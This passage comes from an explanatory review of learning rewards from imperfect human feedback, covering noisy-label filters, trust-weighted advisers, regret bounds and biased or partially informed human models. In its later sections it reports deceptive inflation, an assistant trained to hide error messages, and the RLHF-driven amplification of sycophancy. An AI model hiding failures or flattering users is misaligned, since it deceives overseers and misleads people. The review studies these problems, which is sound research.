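| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips have a total reward below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a step ten steps before the last counts about a third as much |

They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect adviser and with the Skip and Equal advisers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that can give wrong answers at random. On the hardest walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than the perfect adviser. One possible reason is that the perfect adviser has to choose every time, so it reports a trivial difference as firmly as a large one.

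The 10% rate is assumed rather than measured in people. By the formula, collecting about 1.6 times as many answers should make up for it. In practice, though, the number of answers is fixed, and a neural network can memorise individual mistakes. An early error in the reward also changes what the agent does, and therefore which clips the adviser sees later.

### Discarding or reversing suspect answers

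Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use this to find wrong answers. Their program measures how surprising each answer is to the current reward model, as −ln P(answer). It then does one of three things:

1. If the surprise is below a lower threshold, it trains on the answer.
2. If the surprise is above a higher threshold, it reverses the answer and trains on that.
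3. If the surprise is in between, it leaves the answer out.

The lower threshold is based on how surprising a flipped answer must be. Suppose the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.74, which is a surprise of at most 0.3. If somebody flips one of these answers, its probability is then at most 0.26 and its surprise at least 1.35. RIME calculates the threshold from the most surprising answer among those it classed as trustworthy at the last update. Correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour can also be surprising, so RIME adds some tolerance, which shrinks during training.

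A filter like this can reinforce its own mistakes, so it needs a reasonable reward model from the start. RIME therefore first trains the model to predict the novelty reward that PEBBLE uses for early exploration. Cheng and colleagues found RIME much more robust than earlier methods in simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with randomly flipped answers. Later researchers say it performs well at error rates of up to 30%.

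*CANDERE-COACH* applies a similar idea to praise and criticism. A classifier learns to recognise labels that are probably wrong, and the program filters them out or relabels them before updating the policy. With limited and partly wrong feedback, this method did better than Deep COACH, and filtering with relabelling did better than filtering alone. But when the labels used to pretrain the classifier also contained errors, filtering alone did poorly on a pole-balancing task because those errors had corrupted the classifier.

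### Mistakes that fit the pattern

Both filters assume that wrong answers disagree with the rest. Suppose an adviser watches the corridor through a camera with a dark patch over cell 3, and so always prefers a clip that ends in cell 2 to one that ends in cell 3, but answers every other comparison correctly. If one comparison in ten is between two such clips, the error rate is 10%, the same as for B-Pref's Mistake adviser.

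If the errors were random slips, ten answers about cells 2 and 3 would produce a wrong majority about once in 7,000 tries. But the formula for flipped answers applies to each pair of clips separately, with its own e, and the dark patch makes e equal to 1 for this pair. The majority is therefore wrong whether there are ten answers or a thousand. As with Griffith and colleagues' labels, a low average error rate does not prevent a wrong majority.

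A filter cannot find the mistake either, because all the adviser's answers fit the false order of cells 4, 2, 3, 1, 0. A reward model that has learned this order predicts the wrong answers, so the filter keeps them. If a second adviser with a better camera then judged the pair correctly, RIME might reverse the correct answer.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on the clips being compared. Their simulated advisers flipped 10% to 40% of correct answers, choosing which ones in several ways:

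| Noise | The adviser tends to be wrong when |
|---|---|
| Similarity | The two clips are alike, either in their raw numbers or in a network's compressed description of them |
| Magnitude | The clips differ in how much force the robot uses, or how far its hand moves |
| Margin | The current reward model gives the two clips nearly equal totals |
| Hybrid | A mixture of margin and one of the other conditions holds |
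| Adversarial | The wrong answer would surprise the reward model least |

The experiments used three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each setting. On the walking and running tasks at a 10% error rate, RIME's average score was lower with the other kinds of error than with random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). The share was 46% at a 20% error rate, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On a running task with 40% of answers wrong, RIME scored 309 with random flips, 2 with margin noise and almost zero with one of the hybrids.

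Magnitude noise was often easier to handle than random flips. At a 40% noise rate on a button-pressing task, RIME scored 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to treat any answer about a clip with large forces as unreliable. Noise based on raw similarity was sometimes mild as well, since confusing two nearly identical clips does little harm.

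The 83% figure counts any lower average as a win for the structured noise, even where the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also tuned the mixture in one hybrid separately for each task and error rate, which gave that hybrid an advantage over random flips. Margin noise depends on the program's uncertainty, which a human adviser cannot see, though people may well find the same pairs difficult.

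The study also reports that methods without a filter can beat RIME in most settings. This holds for the running task, where RIME had the highest average final score in only 6 of 32 settings. But it scored highest in 16 of 32 settings on a two-legged walking task and 23 of 32 on a four-legged one, a respectable record against three other methods. The study is stronger evidence that RIME becomes unreliable with structured errors than that filtering is useless.

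The most realistic advisers in the study were three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can compare images. They chose between pictures from a pole-balancing task and from a simulated soccer task, and Li and colleagues measured how often they were wrong:

| Version | Pole-balancing errors | Soccer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Middle | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Largest | 0.8% | 29.6% |

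On the pole task, the smallest model answered wrongly almost half the time. The agent trained with its answers still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was flipped at random. Most of the model's errors were about nearly identical pictures, so the learned reward was still right about the differences that mattered. With the two larger models, random flips at the same rate did less harm than the models' own errors, but these results come from single runs. No agent learned the soccer task.

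A designer who knows which clips an adviser tends to misjudge can leave out the answers about those clips. On one walking task with similarity noise, this worked better than RIME alone. Finding out what the adviser misjudges is harder. Li and colleagues leave how often people make such errors to future studies.

### A trust value for each adviser

RIME looks at answers one by one and ignores who gave them. When several people advise an agent, that information can be very useful. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the reward model learns together with a trust value t for each adviser. The probability that an adviser prefers the first clip is

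P = 1 / [1 + exp(−t(R₁ − R₂))]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the clips. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate β for each adviser, except that t can be negative, for someone who tends to prefer the worse clip.

The method, called TTP, adjusts the reward and the trust values at the same time. An adviser's trust value, t, rises when their answers agree with the current reward and falls when they contradict it. A random adviser's answers do neither on average, so t drifts back towards zero. When t is negative, each answer counts as its opposite.

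An adviser who always names the worse of two clips is more useful than one who answers at random, because the agent can learn to reverse the answers. Once it does, each answer gives one full bit of information, as much as a perfectly honest adviser's. An adviser who is wrong 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits per answer, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, and one who is wrong half the time gives none.

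Knowing which adviser gave each answer also explains the gain over pooling. Suppose three perfect advisers and one perfect liar each give a quarter of the answers. A program that ignores names gets about 0.19 bits from each answer, because a quarter of them are in effect flipped at random, while a program that has identified the liar gets a full bit from every answer, including the liar's.

Hosseini and colleagues tested a group of advisers that included a liar on a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. The agent trained with TTP succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent that learned from the true reward. RIME reached about half of TTP's success rate, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. When an adviser who answered at random replaced the liar, all the methods learned and the gap narrowed. RIME was at a disadvantage because it was designed for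 scattered mistakes and did not use the advisers' identities.

In another experiment, five advisers gave 500 answers about a walking task. With two honest advisers and three random ones, the agent scored 263. Replacing one of the random advisers with a liar raised the score to 533. The replacement helped in three of four such comparisons, but each score averaged only five runs, and the advantage disappeared by 3,000 answers.

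All these advisers were programs that never changed their behaviour. A liar that reversed only some answers, chosen at random, got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the agent mostly ignored its answers. A cleverer liar could answer honestly most of the time, get a high trust value, and lie only about the comparisons that matter. TTP uses a single trust value for each adviser, so it cannot represent such a liar or an honest expert who is reliable about one part of the task and ignorant about another.

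### Two stories that fit equally well

A more basic problem is that the answers alone cannot show who is lying. Suppose Ann and Ben say that the corridor agent should move right, and Carl says it should move left. This could mean that right is better and Carl is lying, or that left is better and Ann and Ben are lying.

Both explanations fit any number of answers equally well. The formula contains trust and reward only in the product t(R₁ − R₂), which stays the same if the sign of every trust value and every reward is reversed. For example, the model gives Ann a 0.88 probability of saying "right" whether the difference in reward is 2 and her trust is 1, or the difference is −2 and her trust is −1. But an agent that follows the first reward goes to the goal, while one that follows the second moves away from it.

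Identifying the honest advisers requires information beyond their answers. A designer might know that Ann is honest, include a few comparisons with known answers, or check the result against a task reward. TTP relies on honest advisers outnumbering liars. It starts with a reward of zero for every clip and the same positive trust in every adviser, so the first update works like a vote. Once the reward favors the majority's answers, trust in those who disagree begins to fall.

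Hosseini and colleagues compared this start with one that had a large random reward, using 200 simulated runs for each group. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed the right way.

| Advisers | Start from zero | Start from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 liar | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 liars | 0% | 62.5% |

A large random reward effectively sets the program's direction before any adviser has answered, and the program then treats advisers who agree with that direction as reliable. This explains why the honest majority no longer guarantees success, but not why the rates in the first two rows are well below half.

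With ten advisers, starting from zero gave the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever honest advisers outnumbered liars. It was right about half the time when their numbers were equal, and wrong when there were more liars. Advisers who answered at random had little effect. Two honest advisers can therefore outvote one liar when the rest are guessing, but a larger group that shares a falsehood will outvote the honest one, even if everyone gives more answers.

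### Guarantees against the worst case

Experiments test only the errors that researchers think of, whereas a theoretical guarantee covers every pattern of errors up to a certain limit. Such guarantees usually bound regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees each honest answer and can flip up to F of them. False answers do the most damage when they concern behaviour about which the agent has little other evidence. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to answers about such behaviour, and it sets the weight before each answer arrives so that the adversary cannot influence it. The drawback is that honest answers about such behaviour also count for less.

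If the agent maximises its average return, the regret bound has a term for honest uncertainty that grows with √K and a term for flipped answers that is proportional to F. If the agent instead maximises the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, the first term is about 4.5 times as large and the second is 20 times as large. A few lies about the worst outcomes can change the part of the reward that such an agent depends on. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer knows an upper limit for F.

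Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study M advisers who all answer in every episode. An adviser's error in an episode is the gap between the probability that this adviser prefers the agent's attempt and the probability that an ideal adviser would. Over all K episodes, the errors of each adviser may add up to at most ω. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm guarantees a regret of

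√(K/M) + ω

One method adjusts the weight of each comparison to allow for imperfect answers. Pooling the answers as if they were all correct can, in the worst case, produce a regret of ω√K, up to a maximum of K.

With 10,000 episodes, 4 advisers and an ω of 20, the guarantee is 50 + 20 = 70, while the loss from pooling could reach 2,000. These figures omit constants, so they show only how the terms compare. With 100 advisers, the first term falls from 50 to 10, but the second stays at 20. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case, so beyond a certain point it is better to look for more accurate advisers than to add more advisers.

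The limit ω applies to every adviser, including the worst. An adviser whose probabilities are off by 0.1 in every episode has an ω of 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and 10,000 after 100,000. The guaranteed bound on loss per episode therefore stays at or above 0.1 however long the agent trains.

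## Systematic bias and the limits of inferring what people want

A systematic bias is an error that remains however much advice the agent collects. The adviser whose camera had a dark patch made this kind of error, and so would an adviser who rated a robot's attempt one point too high whenever the robot moved smoothly.

A designer who knew that an adviser gives smooth attempts an extra point could subtract it. But the agent can't detect the extra point from the ratings alone, because this adviser gives a smooth attempt that deserves a 6 the same rating that an unbiased adviser gives an attempt that deserves a 7. The agent therefore needs an assumption about the adviser that doesn't come from the ratings.

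### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They allow the agent to know exactly what a person would do in every state, so that further observation can teach it nothing. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour π comes from a goal, the reward R, and a way of pursuing it, the planner p. In symbols, p(R) = π.
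2. The agent observes π, but neither p nor R.
3. Every reward fits every behaviour if the planner is suitable. For instance, a planner that produces π whatever the reward is fits all of them.
4. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not single out the true one.
5. The agent therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing them.

Suppose a person in the corridor always walks right. At least four pairs explain this, and an agent that wanted to help would act differently under each:

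| The person's goal | The person's planner | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 4 | Picks the best move | Go to cell 4 |
| Avoid cell 4 | Picks the worst move | Stay away from cell 4 |
| None | Moves right whatever the goal | Anything |
| Step right for its own sake | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Go back and forth, collecting steps right |

The second pair reverses both the planner and the goal in the first. A planner that chooses the worst actions for the opposite goal behaves exactly like one that chooses the best actions for the real goal, just as reversing every adviser's trust value and every reward left the predicted answers unchanged. Watching the person in corridors with the exit on the left would rule out a fixed habit of moving right, but not the reversed pair, which would still predict every step.

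The fourth premise is the surprising one, because a preference for simple explanations usually solves problems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. The last two pairs may be simpler than the true pair, since a program that already contains the person's behaviour can generate them in about a line. The true pair would also have to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

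The greater complexity of the true pair is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. The argument holds without this conjecture because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one in any reasonable language, and acting on the reversed pair would lead to the worst possible behaviour.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. With such assumptions, an agent can still infer something about what people want despite this result. For example, assuming that people usually do better than the worst possible at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair, but the agent still wouldn't know which particular mistakes they make.

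### Learning the bias from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. An agent that instead attributes the behaviour to a craving for short-term pleasure may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

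One approach is to learn a model of the person's planning from data. A neural network takes a map and a reward and predicts the person's behaviour. This approach assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and each of its two versions adds a further assumption. In the first, the agent knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then looks for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the others. In the second, the agent knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

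The test used 12 simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of the 12 also made random slips. The table averages the published results for each half. Each figure is the reward an agent earned by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Demonstrators without slips | Demonstrators with slips |
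|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 |
| Network that assumes noisily rational choice | 75 | 85 |
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal choice | 96 | 48 |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 3 | 3 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This is true of the demonstrators without slips, for whom the exact calculation did best even though most of them were biased. For the demonstrators with slips, the exact calculation failed badly and learning the bias was worthwhile. The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since nothing in the program favored the true pair over a wrong one. No people took part, and it is a strong assumption that someone has the same biases in every task.

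If the agent knows the bias, it can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the agent can't tell which one it is, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### How wrong can the model be?

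No model of people will be exact, so designers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for an agent that learns from unlimited demonstrations:

| The agent's assumption | The truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational choice with one β | Noisily rational choice with another β | The agent ranks all policies correctly |
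| Noisily rational choice | Another rule, but the best action is always the likeliest | The agent finds the best policy, but may misjudge others |
| One discount factor, or one idea of how actions work | Another | The agent may get the best policy wrong |
| Optimal choice | Anything else | No guarantee |

The second row covers many kinds of sloppiness, but not someone who habitually takes a detour, because that person's most likely action is not the best one.

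The third row poses a problem because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5 now, so the person takes the 1. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward must be below 1.37. It therefore also takes the 1 when acting for the person, even though the 4 is worth 2.9 under the agent's own discount factor. Further observations of the same choice would not correct this error.

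In these results, a learned reward counts as correct only if it gives exactly the right optimal policy or ranking. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to do little harm, but do not prove it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead studies how large the error in the reward can be.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model is enough to make the inferred reward badly wrong. To prove this, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, with differences only in tiny ranges around the actions that happen to be in the data. It would take remarkable bad luck to meet such a person. Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

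average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger if behaviour responds more sharply to changes in the reward. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the mean squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the limit on the typical error requires a model with a quarter of the D.

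The condition is roughly that people's preferences do not switch back and forth as a reward grows. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates this seemingly harmless condition.

They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As they made the agent's model more like the players, its error in inferring the reward shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the player in this test was a single program that imitated all ten people. The unknown reward was also just one number, the position of the pad, and a richer reward would leave more room for error.

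### Errors the adviser cannot see

An adviser who reasons well can still mislead the agent if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the person sees no error message, the assistant may not have tried to install anything, or it may have failed and hidden the message.

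Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and an untouched computer 0. A person who thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure values that log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. With β at 1, this person prefers the empty log to the visible failure 98% of the time, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. A person would prefer the visible failure only if they were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden one.

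Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the behaviour looks better than it is. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to make a good impression. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 6, but the person is only half sure that it happened and values it at 3. A long log that proves every step wastes some of the person's time and lowers the real value to 5, but the person now values the result at 5 too, so the assistant learns to write the log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the situation fully determines what the person sees, a policy that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true reward shows at least one of these faults.

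The proof assumes that people otherwise answer by the noisily rational formula, which is a generous assumption. The problem has also appeared in practice. Lang and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people misjudged the movements of a simulated robot hand, and cite two 2024 studies that found deceptive behaviour in systems trained with feedback from people who had limited time or saw only part of the result.

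A designer who knows what the person believes can sometimes correct the resulting error. In the example, the designer knows that −1.2 is 0.8 times the value of an untouched computer plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure. If other answers show that the untouched computer is worth 0, the hidden failure must be worth −6. Without those answers, many pairs of values fit, and the agent may choose a very bad one. It's also hard to know what a person believes about thousands of log lines they haven't read.

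### Answers that please

People can also have all the information they need to judge a response and still prefer one that tells them what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants across a range of writing tasks. They also found that people comparing responses tended to prefer those that matched the user's views over accurate ones, so the training data probably contributed to the sycophancy.

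*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses are overrepresented among the high-scoring responses the model gave before RLHF. Suppose people choose the agreeing response 55% of the time when a user has made a false claim. A reward model trained on these choices scores agreement ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, above correction, so a language model that only maximised this score would always agree.

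Designers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, training with τ at 0.1 raises that to 76%. With τ at 1, it rises to only 34%, but the model would also learn less from the good advice in the same data.

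The paper measured this tilt in the reward across several models and datasets, and the tilt predicted whether agreement would rise or fall. Because some of the tests deliberately added the bias to the data, they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from people's comparisons.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* suggests a further cause. A person may reject a response because it is false or because it is unpleasant to read, and a single score doesn't show which. This explanation is plausible but remains a proposal. If it is right, asking people about accuracy and tone separately should help, provided they can recognise a false answer.

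### Training that changes the adviser

This section has so far treated the adviser's bias as constant, but the process of giving advice can also change it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately changed it by training people to answer according to a chosen formula. People's answers then conformed closely to that formula. But in a follow-up, people had to apply the training to a new task, and for one of the formulas their answers no longer conformed, perhaps because the work was too tiring.

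The aim of these experiments was to change how people express their goals without changing the goals. The researchers knew the reward, so they could check people's answers against it. Judgments of essays or medical advice have no such reference, and training that makes them more consistent might also teach people what to want.

People also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people answered differently because they believed they were teaching a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. A designer may want this, but it means that the answers are not a direct record of what people prefer.

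An agent can also reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, simulated users who repeatedly chose between options with unknown success rates. Biased users tended to see a failure as a success if they already believed the option was good. After 1,000 choices, they had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users, because some had permanently settled on a bad option. A sycophantic assistant would make this worse by confirming what the user already thinks.

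Biechy and colleagues also proved that an agent cannot always detect a bias by watching what users choose. Suppose a user always mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to work 60% of the time, and the user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really worked 60% of the time. Programs trained to tell the two users apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The proof covers only this fixed kind of misperception. It remains an open question whether watching users' choices can reveal a bias that depends on their beliefs.

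An active test can detect that second kind of bias in simulation. The agent makes an option fail repeatedly, and unbiased users soon give it up while biased users keep choosing it. The test took 16 rounds to separate the two groups clearly when the agent controlled the choices, and 27 when users chose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real users, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

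The agent in these proofs does not know how often the options succeed, but in the same simulations, an observer who saw the actual outcomes could identify the biased users without interfering. A designer may therefore do better by including some questions with known answers than by provoking failures.

Without known answers, it is hard to say when influence becomes manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly, as judged by their own reward, but the agent could apply this definition only if it already knew that reward.

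### A 60/40 split

The discussion so far has assumed that people share one goal. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a detailed one. Sixty prefer the short answer and 40 the detailed one, and nobody makes a mistake. A single reward model trained on these choices scores the short answer ln(60/40), or 0.41, above the detailed one. It would learn the same difference from 100 people who all slightly preferred the short answer but often chose the other by mistake. An agent that maximises the score then gives everyone the short answer, including the 40 people who prefer the detailed one.

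The program can tell the two cases apart if it records who answered and asks each person more than once. The table shows what to expect from two similar questions, each with a 60/40 result:

| Choices | Two groups with steady tastes | One group that often slips |
|---|---|---|
| Short both times | 60 people | 36 people |
| One of each | 0 people | 48 people |
| Detailed both times | 40 people | 16 people |

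A designer can use such patterns to learn a separate reward model for each person or group. Lang and colleagues mention work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Park and colleagues on cases where the program cannot directly observe which type of preference a person has. The designer can also use a model that predicts a range of rewards instead of one number. If 60 people value an answer at 1 and 40 value it at −1, the average is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98. An answer that everyone values at 0.2 has the same average but no spread, so the designer can use the spread to detect disagreement that the average hides.

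Methods that look for unreliable advisers can make the dispute harder to see. The method of Hosseini and colleagues would probably assign negative trust values to the 40 if they disagreed with the majority on most questions. The program would then treat their honest answers as lies and reverse them.

Even with a perfect record of the disagreement, the designer must still decide how to resolve it. Suppose each of the 60 gains 1 from getting the short answer instead of the detailed one, while each of the 40 loses 5 because they cannot follow the short answer. A majority vote favours the short answer, but the average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, which favours the detailed one. Here the agent can avoid the conflict by asking each user which they want, but it cannot do so when one decision affects everyone, such as how fast a delivery robot may drive on a shared pavement. Hong and colleagues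 point out that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values, and Metz and colleagues add that for matters of taste a single true reward may not exist.
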